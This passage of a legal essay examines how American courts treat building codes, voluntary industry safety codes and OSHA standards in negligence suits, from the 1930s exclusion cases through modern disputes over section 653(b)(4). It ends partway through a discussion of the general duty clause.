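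The owner of a building that is properly exempt from a code can still be negligent if the building is dangerous enough. In *2014 NY Slip Op 32218(U)* (2014), a case about a fire escape built before 1929, a New York trial judge cited an earlier ruling that a landlord's common-law duty to keep a building reasonably safe continues regardless of compliance with statutes and regulations. A tenant in an exempt building cannot argue that the landlord broke the code, but can still try to prove negligence in other ways.

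### Who has written the law?

One objection to incorporation by reference is that it lets private committees write binding law. Their members are unelected, and some work for companies that will gain or lose by the result. Negligence per se makes this more serious, because a committee's wording may then determine whether a defendant was careless, and the jury cannot reject that standard.

The usual reply is that legislatures choose what to adopt. Nebraska's legislature named the editions and allowed for exceptions. New York City (2014) modelled its construction codes on those of the International Code Council, a private body, but "extensively modified" the text. Courts also choose whether to accept a legislative standard in civil cases. The California Supreme Court explained, in a passage that the Judicial Council of California reproduces, that such a standard determines civil liability "only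 because the court accepts it".

This reply works well where officials adopt a fixed text that they have read and amended. It is weaker where they adopt a long list of technical standards in bulk, and it would fail if a statute adopted the committee's future standards in advance. New York's rule reduces the problem by treating most breaches of adopted building codes only as evidence of negligence. The danger also depends on whether the committee's requirement was too weak or too strict. If industry members kept it weak, an injured person can usually still argue that compliance was not enough, but a defendant who broke an unnecessarily strict requirement may be unable to argue that it was too strict.

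People also need to be able to read the law that binds them. The International Code Council's *2014 New York City Building Code* (2014) includes a notice reserving the council's rights in the model code behind it. Nebraska lets people view the full text of its adopted codes at two state offices in Lincoln. In *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a non-profit group could rely on fair use, a defence to copyright infringement, when it posted standards that governments had incorporated into law online for free. A bill in Congress, the Pro Codes Act, would preserve copyright in adopted standards if their publishers let the public read them online for free.

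### Laws that give no right to sue

The Minnesota druggist had argued that a statute without a civil remedy could not support a civil claim. Mitchell answered that the common law already gave the family a claim for negligence, and that the statute only showed what care the druggist owed. California's courts reason the same way. In decisions that the Judicial Council of California quotes, they describe negligence per se as a presumption within a negligence claim, not a separate cause of action, and say that the plaintiff "borrows" the statute.

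Some courts have rejected this reasoning. The *Rationale* note quotes *Evers v. Davis*, a 1914 New Jersey decision, in which the court observed that the legislature could have given injured people a civil action but had provided only a penalty. The judges thought they had no right to add a civil action themselves. Traces of that view survive in the state. New Jersey Courts list a 2004 decision against using a hospital patients' rights law as evidence of negligence, and note that this law, unlike a similar one for nursing homes, did not expressly authorise private suits. Kentucky's legislature, by contrast, passed a general statute letting anyone injured by the violation of any statute recover damages.

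A statute that doesn't mention private suits is easier to interpret than one that expressly denies a private right of action, as New York's RAISE Act does. A defendant can argue from the denial that the legislature wanted only officials to enforce the law, and that negligence per se would allow the private suits it ruled out. The plaintiff can answer, as Mitchell did, that a negligence claim exists independently of the statute.

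The plaintiff's answer is more convincing where the defendant already owed a common-law duty, as a druggist does to a customer. Borrowing the statute then changes only how the plaintiff proves carelessness. If the statute creates an entirely new duty, such as filing a report with an agency, a suit for breaching it looks much more like the private action the legislature refused. A legislature that also wants to keep its rules out of ordinary negligence cases can write that into the statute. California did so for its workplace-safety rules until the legislature amended the law in 1999, as the California Supreme Court recounts in *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004).

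## How courts first excluded voluntary codes and then admitted them, 1930s to 1972

A plaintiff cannot base negligence per se on a code that no government has adopted. In the 1930s most American courts also kept such codes from the jury, even as one piece of evidence among others. By 1972 several state supreme courts had rejected that position, and their conditions for admitting codes still affect how lawyers introduce them.

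### Why courts kept codes out

A leading decision excluding voluntary codes arose from an electrocution near Leland, Mississippi. An oil company employee named Whitescarver was putting up a metal pole with an advertising sign at a new filling station. The pole was more than 22 feet long, and he raised it directly under bare 13,000-volt wires that were 19 feet 4 inches high. When one of his helpers asked about the wires, he answered that touching one would only tickle. The current killed Whitescarver and another man and burned three more.

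The plaintiffs' witnesses said that such wires should hang at least 22 feet above a rural highway, while the power company's witnesses thought 18 feet was enough. The company offered a table from the National Electrical Safety Code that also gave 18 feet. The federal Bureau of Standards had issued this code as advice for electric utilities (the NFPA's National Electrical Code is a different document). The trial judge excluded the table, and the jury awarded $7,500.

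In *Mississippi Power & Light Co. v. Whitescarver* (1934), Judge Sibley of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the exclusion of the code. Its writers were not under oath, could not be cross-examined, had no opportunity to explain or qualify what they had written, and might since have changed their minds. The code's preface acknowledged conflicting views and invited criticism. Sibley concluded that the code dealt with "a controversial and developing science" and belonged with medical books, which most courts excluded, rather than with almanacs and mathematical tables, which they admitted.

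He also noted that the company's expert had identified the book but had not said that it supported his own opinion or that electrical experts accepted it as standard. Later courts required such testimony before admitting a code. The exclusion probably had little effect on the verdict, because Sibley thought the height of the wires mattered less than the conduct of two company linesmen, who had seen Whitescarver preparing to raise the pole and had left anyway.

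The rule about medical books went back to an 1853 Massachusetts decision. *Comment on Recent Decisions*, a student note on *Whitescarver* in the *St. Louis Law Review*, lists the other reasons courts had given for it. Scientists disagree, a short passage may misrepresent the author's full view, and jurors may misunderstand a technical text if nobody explains it. The student thought the rule had no place in modern law, and pointed out that a federal court had admitted an engineer's pocketbook in 1897 and that one court had cited in its own opinion the same books it had excluded.

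The note's best argument came from John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the leading treatise on evidence. He argued that people who write with no lawsuit in mind are at least as trustworthy as many witnesses who testify for a fee. The jury in Whitescarver, for example, could hear the company's expert say that 18 feet was enough, but it could not learn that a federal bureau with no stake in the case had published the same figure.

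Courts also objected that voluntary codes lacked the force of law. In *Dewey C. Swaney v. Peden Steel Company* (Sharp, 1963), a construction worker rode on a steel truss as a crane lifted it into place at a church in Raleigh, North Carolina. The bolts at the top of the truss sheared and he fell, losing an arm and the use of his legs. The company that had designed the truss argued that he was negligent, partly because a code of the American Standards Association (ASA), ANSI's predecessor, forbade riding on a load. The state's highest court answered that the legislature had never given this code the force of law, so it would have been inadmissible even if the company had offered it at trial.

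A juror who heard that "the safety code" prohibited riding a load might easily have concluded that Swaney had broken the law. The code would also have been a poor guide to custom. A witness who had been in the business since 1910 testified that all the accident prevention manuals forbade riding the load, but that crews did it anyway. Other witnesses said it was sometimes the safest way to make a connection.

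Sharp called exclusion the majority view and cited a 1961 annotation in *American Law Reports*, 75 A.L.R.2d 778. Each annotation in this series collects decisions from around the country on a single legal question. The majority rule in this one, as other judges quoted it, concerned advisory codes from "governmental bodies". Sharp also applied the rule to codes from voluntary safety councils. That extension was reasonable, since a court that would not trust the government's advice had even less reason to trust a private committee's.

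### The sling at Whippany

The next year, New Jersey's highest court took the opposite view in a case about a lifting sling. Beloit Iron Works had built a paper-making machine for a mill in Whippany. Workers had to move the machine's wire screen, which weighed about a ton, from one section to another. The building left no room for the lifting device that Beloit had planned, so a Beloit engineer designed an A-shaped sling. A steel ring at the top went over a crane hook, two wire cables formed the sides, and a 22-foot steel beam formed the crossbar. Metal clips held the ends of the cables.

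Two of the mill's ironworkers made the sling under the supervision of a Beloit engineer. They mistakenly used 5/8-inch cable instead of 3/4-inch, and they secured each end with two 3/4-inch clips, which were too big for the cable. On June 22, 1958, a cable slipped out of its clips during a lift. The load fell, killing Robert McComish and injuring Robert Toman, who both worked for the mill. A jury awarded $160,000 for McComish's death and $16,500 to Toman.

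The plaintiffs' expert, Isaac Stewart, was an engineer with experience testing cables and clips. He said that accepted practice required at least three clips of the right size, spaced at six times the cable's diameter, or 3¾ inches for this cable. He named five manuals that set out such practices. They were one each from the Army Corps of Engineers, the Navy and the Air Force, an Army handbook for harbor craft crews, and a manual for American Tiger Brand wire rope. All five specified clips smaller than 3/4 inch for 5/8-inch cable. The wire-rope manual called for three clips and the military manuals for four.

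Beloit objected that the manuals were hearsay, but the trial judge admitted them. In *McComish v. DeSoi* (1963), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey ruled for Beloit on this point and ordered a new trial. It treated the manuals as learned treatises. Under New Jersey law at the time, a lawyer could read from a treatise to contradict an expert who accepted it as an authority, but the treatise itself could not be admitted as evidence.

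In *McComish v. DeSoi* (1964), Justice Francis, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court of New Jersey, restored the verdict against Beloit. He answered the complaint that a safety code is only somebody's untested view by distinguishing codes from treatises. A treatise usually gives one expert's opinion, whereas a code "ordinarily represents a consensus of opinion" approved by a significant part of an industry.

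Francis responded less directly to the complaint that nobody can question a code's authors. He required an expert witness to identify the code as an example of practices that generally prevail in the industry. The code then supports the expert's opinion, and the other side can cross-examine the expert about how widely the industry follows the code and whether it fits the case.

Francis limited what a code could prove, to keep jurors from mistaking it for law. The plaintiffs had offered the manuals as evidence of "how to" assemble a sling, as people with experience commonly did it, and not as law or scientific truth. The jury could compare Beloit's conduct with that practice. Francis extended Holmes's rule about custom to the written record of a custom.

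He also said that a party who had no warning that a code would be offered in evidence should get time during the trial to look for qualifications or explanations elsewhere in it, and that the judge must admit any that bear on the passage offered. The judge should exclude unrelated material that might prejudice the jury. The judge generally decides whether the jury receives the whole document or a copy of the relevant page, or only hears the passage read aloud.

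Francis could cite courts that already admitted codes. A 1942 Iowa decision had approved use of the same Bureau of Standards code that Sibley excluded. In a 1929 Alabama case, a witness had called the National Electrical Code the "interior wireman's Bible". Alabama's courts later considered the Bureau of Standards code too. *City of Dothan v. Hardy* notes that a Louisiana court had apparently treated it as an authoritative rule, while the Fifth Circuit had upheld its exclusion. Defendants could also use codes. A Florida court had let a power company prove that its lines met the code's minimum height, though compliance was not a complete defence.

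The distinction between a treatise and a code did not fit the Whippany manuals very well. Four were military manuals and one covered a brand of wire rope, and the opinion does not describe an industry committee behind any of them. A state safety inspector had testified, without objection from Beloit, that codes closer to Francis's description, from the National Safety Council and the ASA, agreed with his own opinion. Under questioning by the plaintiffs' lawyer, Beloit's expert had accepted three of the disputed manuals as authorities. There was little reason to think that the manuals had misled the jury.

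Francis also left a gap in the reasoning by not saying which exception to the hearsay rule applied. Agreement among many experts may make a statement more reliable, but if none of them testifies, it is still a statement made outside the trial.

### Philo's argument that codes ask too little

Philo wrote in 1965 that *McComish* stated what was, or soon would be, the law. He thought it ridiculous to let an expert rely on codes while refusing to show them to the jury. But he also thought that codes usually required less than due care, and wrote that "codified negligence is still negligence." He therefore wanted plaintiffs to use codes to prove that a defendant had failed to meet even an inadequate standard, and to attack the codes when a defendant had complied.

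Part of Philo's explanation was that the ASA gathered existing practices that the interested groups would accept, rather than writing standards to meet a need. The companies behind that consensus had injury rates ranging from fewer than one to forty per million hours worked.

He also argued that companies responded to the cost of accidents. Major industries had greatly reduced injuries in many of their own factories, where they were liable for workers' compensation, but they spent little on the safety of their products because injured users seldom sued. When an industry wrote a product code, it was therefore weighing the cost of a safer product against liability costs that were too low. A tug owner who bears only part of the storm losses has the same incentive to spend too little on safety, although a product code is a written custom.

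The cases partly support his view that codes require too little. The code in *Whitescarver* allowed wires four feet lower than the plaintiffs' witnesses thought safe. But the manuals in *Swaney* prohibited something experienced crews regularly did, and the military manuals in *McComish* called for one more clip than the minimum the plaintiffs' own expert gave. A code can therefore require more than ordinary practice. Its strictness depends on who wrote it and who would pay for complying.

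He advised lawyers to look beyond the code by reading engineering articles and foreign standards and asking what the most careful firms did. If one of those firms had proposed a stricter rule when the committee adopted the standard, its proposal could help show what the final text left out.

Philo expected that defence lawyers would eventually use codes more than plaintiffs' lawyers. He objected to industries offering their own practices as proof of due care unless an expert first testified that those practices were reasonably safe, not just that everyone followed a code.

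### A stepladder in Seattle

Philip Nordstrom bought a stepladder from a Seattle paint shop. He said it buckled under him and threw him onto a cement floor. The manufacturer's witnesses testified that the ladder exceeded the requirements of a 1956 ASA code for portable metal ladders. The jury found for the manufacturer and the shop, and Nordstrom appealed, arguing that the evidence about the code was hearsay.

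In *Nordstrom v. White Metal Rolling and Stamping Corp* (1969), six of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Washington upheld the verdict. Judge Rosellini answered the hearsay objection, which Francis had not done. He took from Wigmore the two conditions behind most hearsay exceptions: the statement must be trustworthy enough that cross-examination would add little, and there must be a need to use it without its author testifying.

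Rosellini said the ladder code met the condition of trustworthiness because 23 organisations had taken part, including manufacturers, labour unions, insurers, engineers, fire fighters and government agencies. They had finished their work before Nordstrom's accident, so they could not have written the code to help the manufacturer in his case, and Rosellini thought such a mixed group could hardly have had a motive to falsify it. He said the code met the condition of necessity because the people who wrote it were too many and too scattered to bring to court.

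Nordstrom also argued that the code was out of date. It was more than ten years old at the trial, but Rosellini measured its age when the ladder was sold, a little over six years after publication. He added that new knowledge affects how much weight a code deserves but does not make it inadmissible. Expert witnesses may also be behind the latest research, and courts do not exclude all experts for that reason. Nordstrom had been free to prove that better standards existed, but he had offered almost no evidence of them.

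The trial judge had told the jurors that the code was not law and that following or breaking it did not settle the question of negligence. Under Rosellini's rule, a judge decides whether a code is relevant, trustworthy and necessary, and the jury then decides how much weight to give it.

Washington's court had to overrule some of its earlier statements to reach this result. In 1964 it had repeated the majority rule, citing only *Whitescarver* as direct authority. Rosellini doubted that the Fifth Circuit would still endorse that decision, because that court had admitted a newspaper clipping about a fire in 1961 as necessary and trustworthy. The Fifth Circuit's *City of Brady, Texas v. Finklea* (1968) gave him more support than he mentioned. An electrician had died while changing the lights at a school football field, and the city argued that its wiring complied with the National Electrical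 Safety Code. The judges doubted that the code was relevant to wiring from 1935, because Texas had not adopted it until 1949. Without mentioning *Whitescarver*, they nevertheless said that courts may consider compliance or non-compliance with the code, and that compliance would not excuse the city.

A federal appeals court was similarly flexible in *Muncie Aviation Corp*, finding no hearsay error in the admission of Federal Aviation Administration advisory circulars. The circulars were relevant as evidence of how pilots customarily landed at airports without a control tower.

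Judge Hale, dissenting in *Nordstrom*, objected that a man who had bought a household stepladder now had to answer a crowd of trade associations and government departments. He called the code, which the American Ladder Institute had apparently helped to sponsor, "palpably self-serving". The witness who presented it was the manufacturer's plant manager, who had not helped to write or adopt it and knew no more than the jury about what had happened at the committee's meetings. Hale also took the code's revisions in 1935, 1948 and 1952 as a sign that it was not especially reliable. He would have admitted mortality tables and tide tables, because so many people use them every day that mistakes tend to be noticed.

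The argument about revisions is weak, because a code that never changed would be worse. Hale's objection to the manufacturers' influence is stronger. A committee can publish a weak requirement without saying anything false, a problem Rosellini did not address by asking whether such a varied committee would lie. If the manufacturers had resisted a sturdier ladder and the other members had settled for less, Nordstrom would have needed a witness who knew about the negotiations, because a plant manager who had only read the finished code could not describe them. Rosellini's rule would be fairer if the party offering a code had to give the other side any records it holds of how the committee reached its decision.

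### A department store ramp

On a dry day in October 1966, Evelyn Lemery left a New Hampshire department store by a sloping ramp that ended in a step of about five inches. She misjudged the step and fell. At trial she offered 1964 National Safety Council standards to show that the store had a safer alternative, because a ramp running straight down to the sidewalk would have had an acceptable slope. The trial judge excluded the standards, and the jury found for the store.

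In *Lemery v. O'Shea Dennis, Inc.* (1972), Chief Justice Kenison of the New Hampshire Supreme Court wrote that most jurisdictions still rejected safety codes as hearsay, while "a growing and modern minority" admitted them. He preferred the minority view, provided that an expert identified the code and showed that the relevant industry or community generally accepted it. He still cited the 1961 annotation for the majority rule, so his count may have been out of date.

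Lemery still lost, because winning the argument about hearsay did not make the Council's standards relevant. She had not shown that the Council issued them before the store built the ramp, or that they called for changes to existing ramps. Without that evidence, Kenison said, the standards did not illustrate the safety practices that prevailed at the relevant time.

### Where the rule stands now

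Massachusetts now clearly admits codes, although Sibley had cited an 1853 decision from that state for excluding them. Section 414, in FindLaw's *Massachusetts Guide to Evidence 2025 Edition* (2025), lets either party in a civil case offer safety rules, government regulations and industry standards as "evidence of the appropriate care under the circumstances". The notes in *Mass. Guid. Evid. 414* trace the section to *Torre v. Harris-Seybold Co.*, a 1980 decision that cited the New Hampshire Supreme Court's opinion in *Lemery*.

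The same notes place limits on the rule that resemble those on negligence per se. A breach is some evidence of negligence but not conclusive. A standard cannot create a duty where the defendant had none, and, as with the sheep pens in *Gorris v. Scott*, the harm must be of the kind the standard was meant to prevent.

The Massachusetts section does not state New York's condition, from Sawyer's case, that the jury must first find that the code represents general custom.

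North Carolina is a likely place to look for a rule that still excludes safety codes. *Swaney* followed an earlier North Carolina decision that had excluded the National Electrical Safety Code, so Sharp's statement was more than a passing remark. Both decisions predate Federal Rule of Evidence 803(18), the learned-treatise exception, and the state rules modelled on it, so a lawyer would have to check whether later rules or decisions have displaced *Swaney* before relying on it. Even a court that excludes a code may let an expert describe the practice in it. In the 1964 Washington case, witnesses had already told the jury about the standards, and the court held that excluding the printed code had not harmed the plaintiff.

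## OSHA standards in negligence suits since 1970

Judges who kept voluntary codes from juries often reasoned that no legislature had enacted them. That objection does not apply to OSHA's standards, which bind employers as federal law, even though many began as consensus codes. But even in states that accept negligence per se, courts have disagreed since the 1970s about whether an injured worker can prove negligence simply by showing that a company broke an OSHA standard. They have drawn opposite conclusions from a sentence about injury claims in the statute that created OSHA.

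### What the Act requires

Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*, more Americans had died from injuries at work between 1966 and 1970 than in the Vietnam War during those years, and such injuries disabled about 2.2 million people a year. Congress thought existing standards inadequate and made the Secretary of Labor responsible for workplace safety nationwide. The Secretary delegates this responsibility to OSHA.

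The Act requires employers to comply with OSHA's specific standards, many of which the agency took from existing ANSI and NFPA codes. They must also obey the general duty clause, which requires each employer to keep the workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to kill or seriously injure employees. A consensus code can help prove that a hazard was recognized, even if compliance with the code was voluntary, because a precaution in the code suggests that the drafting committee knew of the danger. The clause fills gaps between the specific standards. Under OSHRC's decision in *Sun Shipbuilding and Drydock Company*, the Secretary must cite a specific standard if one covers the conduct.

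OSHA enforces both duties mainly through fines. The maximum in January 2026 was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one, according to the law firm Pond Lehocky. The firm's commentator wrote that fines of this size rarely change what large employers do, and that a violation often matters more when it is used in an injury suit.

Most injured workers cannot sue their own employer for negligence, because state workers' compensation laws provide benefits regardless of fault and usually bar negligence claims in return. Railway workers are an exception, because the Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908 (FELA) lets them sue their employer for negligence. Workers covered by state compensation can still sue other companies, such as the general contractor on a building site. Many of the leading cases on OSHA standards therefore come from railways and building sites.

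### Two readings of section 653(b)(4)

The disputed sentence, section 653(b)(4) of Title 29 of the United States Code, is a savings clause, a provision that leaves other legal duties and remedies in place. Under it, the Act leaves workers' compensation laws as they are. Nor does the Act "enlarge or diminish or affect in any other manner" the rights and obligations that employers and employees have, under statutes or the common law, when an employee is hurt, falls ill or dies because of work.

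Courts agree that a worker cannot sue simply because a company broke an OSHA standard, but they disagree about whether a worker who already has a negligence claim can use the standard to prove it.

Michael Pratico was changing the bearings on a railway car, which meant lifting a metal box with 2,000 to 3,000 pounds of force. Railways ordinarily used a small jack with a ratchet that held the load. Pratico's employer owned some of these jacks but also used a home-made lever, a bent pipe about ten and a half feet long resting on a fulcrum. Pratico sat on the end of the pipe to keep the box up while another man reached inside. The box dropped, and the pipe threw Pratico into the air. He landed on his lower back and was permanently disabled.

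An OSHA standard on jacks required workers to block or otherwise secure a load as soon as they had raised it, but nobody had done so. The trial judge ruled that a lever was not a jack and struck the evidence about the standard. The jury put Pratico's damages at $227,000 but found him 80 percent responsible, so he received about $45,000.

Bownes (1985), writing for the federal appeals court in Boston in *Pratico v. Portland Terminal Company*, first had to decide whether the lever in the case was a jack, since the OSHA standard was ambiguous. OSHA had copied every provision of the standard word for word from ANSI's 1943 code for jacks, so he used that edition to interpret the current federal rule, although ANSI had since revised the code twice. The 1943 edition covered all portable, manually operated jacks except those supplied with cars, which was broad enough to include the lever. The trial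 judge had relied on the 1981 edition, which covered fewer types.

Bownes then held that section 653(b)(4) did not prevent a breach of an OSHA standard from being negligence per se. He reasoned that the railway's duty to take care came from FELA and that the OSHA standard only specified what that duty required. Negligence per se treats a breach of the standard as irrefutable proof that the behaviour was unreasonable, rather than making reasonable behaviour unreasonable.

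Bownes also relied on a letter that Laurence Silberman, the Labor Department's chief lawyer, had sent to a House subcommittee while Congress was considering the bill. A society of insurance managers feared that injured workers would use it to bypass workers' compensation and sue in federal court. Silberman answered that the bill would in no way affect the existing law on compensation "or private tort actions". Bownes concluded that Congress had wanted only to protect the compensation system.

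This ruling helped Pratico greatly because, under another FELA rule, a worker's own carelessness does not reduce the award if the railway's breach of a safety statute contributed to the injury. Bownes held that OSHA standards counted as safety statutes for this purpose and ordered a new trial.

Chief Judge Campbell dissented. He said that the wording of the jack standard was unclear and that the Secretary of Labor, who had the authority to interpret it, had never said whether it covered a lever. An employer could not easily know that it was breaking such a standard. Campbell would have required a clear-cut violation before taking the question of negligence away from the jury.

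Seven years later, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected Bownes's reading. Charles Ries, an Amtrak machinist, had slipped on the bottom step of a concrete stairway at work and reinjured an ankle he had hurt at home four days earlier. The slip-resistant tread was missing and the edge of the step had worn away, in breach of an OSHA standard on stairs. The jury assessed his damages at $37,130 and found him 75 per cent responsible. The trial judge applied the same FELA rule as Bownes and so held Amtrak liable for the whole amount instead of a $9,282.50 share.

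In *Ries III v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*, Cowen (1992) began with the text of section 653(b)(4). He wrote that even if negligence per se only defined an existing duty and did not "enlarge" it, the doctrine could hardly be said not to "affect" liability when it raised the damages Amtrak owed from $9,282.50 to $37,130. He gave the Silberman letter little weight, since Silberman was not a legislator and mentioned only workers' compensation because that was all he had been asked about. Cowen held that breach of an OSHA standard was only evidence for the jury to consider.

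Cowen's reading of the text is the more persuasive one. If section 653(b)(4) protected only workers' compensation, its second half would add little to the first. But his reading also makes his own result harder to defend. Evidence of a breach can affect liability too, so the words "affect in any other manner," taken literally, would keep OSHA standards out of negligence trials altogether. Loose and Brown (2000), in *The Use of OSHA Regulations in Negligence Cases*, quote his answer that the evidence does not itself affect liability and only the inferences that jurors draw from it do. This is a thin distinction, since a lawyer offers the evidence so that jurors will draw those inferences.

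Few courts have gone that far, and there is a practical reason not to. Bownes quoted a 1963 maritime decision in which the judges asked how a jury could tell whether a workplace met the standard of safety if nobody told it what the standard was. Admitting the standard as evidence gives the jury that information and still leaves it to decide what reasonable care required. This compromise is sensible, though it does not follow easily from the statute's wording.

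### Courts that treat a breach as evidence

Ohio's highest court followed Cowen in the case of Martin Hernandez, a roofer who slipped from a fixed ladder at a car dealership. There was evidence that the ladder rose two and a half feet above the roof, a foot less than OSHA required. Pfeifer (1995), in *Hernandez v. Martin Chevrolet, Inc*, observed that negligence per se helps a plaintiff significantly because the jury decides only whether the defendant broke the rule. Giving OSHA standards that effect would let the Act change the duties owed to injured workers, which Congress had prohibited. The court reinstated the trial judge's decision to end the case without a trial.

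In a Delaware case, Scott Considine was installing insulation in a new house when one leg of his ladder went into an uncovered four-by-eleven-inch ventilation opening that another subcontractor's employee had cut in the floor. He broke both wrists and sued the general contractor, Toll Brothers. Before trial he dropped his ordinary negligence claim and relied entirely on OSHA standards. The judge told the jury that violating those standards was negligence per se, and the jury found for Considine.

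The Delaware Supreme Court ordered a new trial in *Toll Bros. v. Considine* (1998). Justice Walsh explained that Delaware courts had treated a breach of OSHA's construction standards as negligence per se because the state's labor secretary had adopted them after 1970. In 1992 the United States Supreme Court held that a state could not keep such rules in force unless the federal government had approved its plan for workplace safety. Delaware had no approved plan and did not respond to the ruling, so its rules lapsed. The federal standards remained, but under section 653(b)(4) they did not affect the common law. Considine could still use them at his second trial as part of what Walsh called the "total mix" of reasonable conduct.

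The outcome in Delaware fits awkwardly with section 653(b)(4), which says the Act does not "diminish" common-law rights. Toll Brothers would have faced negligence per se under the state's own safety rules, but avoided it because federal law had displaced those rules. Delaware could have prevented this by obtaining federal approval for a state plan, but a worker injured before it did so had a weaker claim than section 653(b)(4) suggests.

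A worker can still have a strong case under the evidence-only rule. Rolando Fernandes was laying a sewer pipe in New Jersey when the trench wall collapsed and buried him up to his chest. OSHA required protection against cave-ins in trenches deeper than five feet, and in shallower ones if a competent person saw signs of a possible collapse. Witnesses put the depth at the point of collapse between four feet and five feet eight inches. If liability had depended entirely on a breach of the standard, the trial could have centered on a few inches of depth. But the jury could also consider testimony that the trench had caved in fifteen to twenty times in the previous four days, and it found the general contractor liable.

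New Jersey's highest court upheld that verdict in *Rolando Fernandes v. DAR Development Corp* (Cuff, 2015). The appeal concerned whether the jury should have considered Fernandes's own carelessness, but Cuff also restated that breach of an OSHA standard is only evidence of negligence, and only if the plaintiff belongs to the class of people the standard protects. Cuff listed professional organisations' standards alongside statutes and regulations as sources of the standard of care, and noted that breach of an industry standard is not conclusive either. In New Jersey, therefore, an OSHA standard copied from an ANSI code has much the same formal effect at trial as the ANSI code itself, although jurors may well take a federal regulation more seriously.

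Arizona went further in a suit by Richard Pruett, who had fallen four storeys from the roof of an unfinished office building and sued its owner and the general contractor. In 1976 the state's court of appeals held that OSHA standards could not be used even as evidence against them. The court cited section 653(b)(4) and also reasoned that Arizona law did not hold a company responsible for safety duties it had handed to an independent contractor. Loose and Brown point out that the Arizona Supreme Court had since recognised such responsibility, in 1990 and 1992, and they expected a court to decide Pruett's case differently by 2000. They practised at a Phoenix firm that brought injury suits and would have benefited from that change, but they were right that one of the decision's two grounds no longer held.

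### Counting the states

In a count Loose and Brown published in the July 2000 issue of *Arizona Attorney*, eight states treated breach of an OSHA standard as negligence per se, 25 admitted it as some evidence of negligence, and five (Arizona, California, Maryland, Michigan and Mississippi) excluded it.

Those figures are useful only as history, because the count relied on a 1990 treatise and was out of date when it appeared. It listed Delaware under negligence per se two years after Walsh had ruled the other way. It also listed Wisconsin, where an appeals court had rejected negligence per se that April, and Indiana, whose highest court had rejected it in a railway case that Bownes discussed in 1985. Colorado was on the list too, but in *Canape v. Petersen* a Colorado trial judge had refused to instruct the jury on negligence per se over a dangerous roof, and the state's court of appeals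 agreed that the instruction would have violated section 653(b)(4). Of the eight states listed under negligence per se, only Idaho, Iowa, Tennessee and Washington remain. The count omitted Ohio, and California had amended its law in 1999.

The figures for the federal courts should be read with similar care. Loose and Brown placed the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, among the courts that accept negligence per se, as Bownes had done. Yet in one of the decisions they both cited, the court began by saying that OSHA standards do not establish negligence per se. The Sixth Circuit approved a negligence per se instruction under Tennessee law in 1984, but said in a product case the next year that OSHA standards could never provide a basis for liability.

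Skowron (2020), in *Treating OSHA Violations as Negligence Per Se*, reviewed the federal and state decisions and reported that many courts refuse to treat breaches of OSHA standards as negligence per se. CLM, an association for people who manage insurance claims and lawsuits, likewise says that most federal circuits have rejected negligence per se and that many state courts accept a breach as some evidence of negligence. This middle position therefore remains the common one, and a minority of jurisdictions allow negligence per se.

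Skowron thinks the minority is right. He argues that negligence per se is discretionary, so applying it to OSHA violations is consistent with the Act. This is a stronger argument than Bownes's use of the Silberman letter. If a state court chooses to borrow a federal standard, as it might borrow one from a city ordinance, then state law changes the defendant's liability, and section 653(b)(4) limits only what the federal Act does.

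In a 2010 article in the *American University Law Review*, Barbara Kritchevsky argued that courts should not treat breaches of federal law as negligence per se. Most courts treat state and federal laws alike for this purpose, and she found that very few had considered what this meant for the division of power between the states and the federal government. A state legislature that dislikes how courts use its own statute can amend it, but it cannot amend an OSHA standard. It can still tell its courts how to use OSHA standards in negligence cases, which weakens her objection.

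### Workers who sue someone else's employer

A court that accepts negligence per se must still decide whom an OSHA standard protects. In one case, Anthony Melerine, who worked for one of a shipowner's contractors, was helping to move a heavy mooring post across the ship with the ship's own crane. Another contractor, Avondale Shipyards, supplied the crane operator. When the load snagged, Melerine pulled on the lifting line to free it. The line struck the scaffold he was standing on, and he fell and hurt his back. An OSHA standard called for a tag line, a rope that lets a worker guide a load from a safe distance.

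In *Melerine v. Avondale Shipyards, Inc.* (Rubin, 1981), the Fifth Circuit held that OSHA standards protect only an employer's own employees. Because Melerine was not Avondale's employee, Avondale owed him ordinary care but did not have to comply with OSHA's tag-line standard for his benefit. Melerine also relied on an ANSI standard that made crane operators responsible for operations under their direct control. The court held that this standard could not support negligence per se because OSHA had never adopted it for ship repairs, so it was not a legislative enactment.

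Rubin acknowledged the opposing argument in a footnote. The general duty clause protects an employer's own employees, but the separate duty to comply with specific standards is not worded that way. The Act's stated purpose is to protect every working man and woman. Other courts had accepted this broader reading, and the Sixth Circuit's 1984 decision extended an employer's duty to independent contractors' employees who worked in its facility.

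In lawsuits, the narrow reading oddly limits the protection of OSHA standards largely to workers whom compensation laws bar from suing, and denies it to those who can sue. Graves reopened the question for the Fifth Circuit in 2018, so a lawyer there can no longer rely on Rubin's decision alone.

On building sites, the dispute also involves OSHA's practice of citing one company for hazards that another created, which plaintiffs find useful. In *Fernandes*, for example, the plaintiff's expert called the general contractor the "controlling employer" and said it had to monitor the subcontractor's compliance. Under OSHA's construction rules, a prime contractor also keeps overall responsibility for compliance, regardless of its agreements with subcontractors.

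*Threat of the Multi Employer Doctrine* (2022) argues that courts should not extend this practice to negligence law. Its main example is a company that settles OSHA violations that other firms committed. While work is stopped so those firms can fix the electrical hazards, the impatient homeowner climbs onto the roof and dies, and his estate uses the settled violations to prove the company's negligence. A court that asks whom the standard protects could reject negligence per se in this example because a homeowner is not a worker. A subcontractor's employee like Considine or Fernandes presents a harder case, because the contractor may control the site well enough to prevent the accident. A rule that ignored the contractor's OSHA responsibilities would leave out part of what a careful contractor does.

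### The general duty clause as a jury instruction

The general duty clause is much less suitable for negligence per se than a rule about ladders or stairs. Sharon Taft did chores on Doane Derricks's farm in Wisconsin, often in exchange for hay. New bales blocked the usual way into the hayloft, so she climbed over a fifteen-foot wall of them, fell, and dropped through an unguarded chute to the barn floor. The trial judge told the jury to find Derricks negligent if the workplace was not free from recognised hazards. A hazard was recognised if Derricks actually knew of it, and jurors could infer his knowledge from evidence that he had warned employees about it. They assigned 55 per cent of the fault to him and 45 per cent to Taft.

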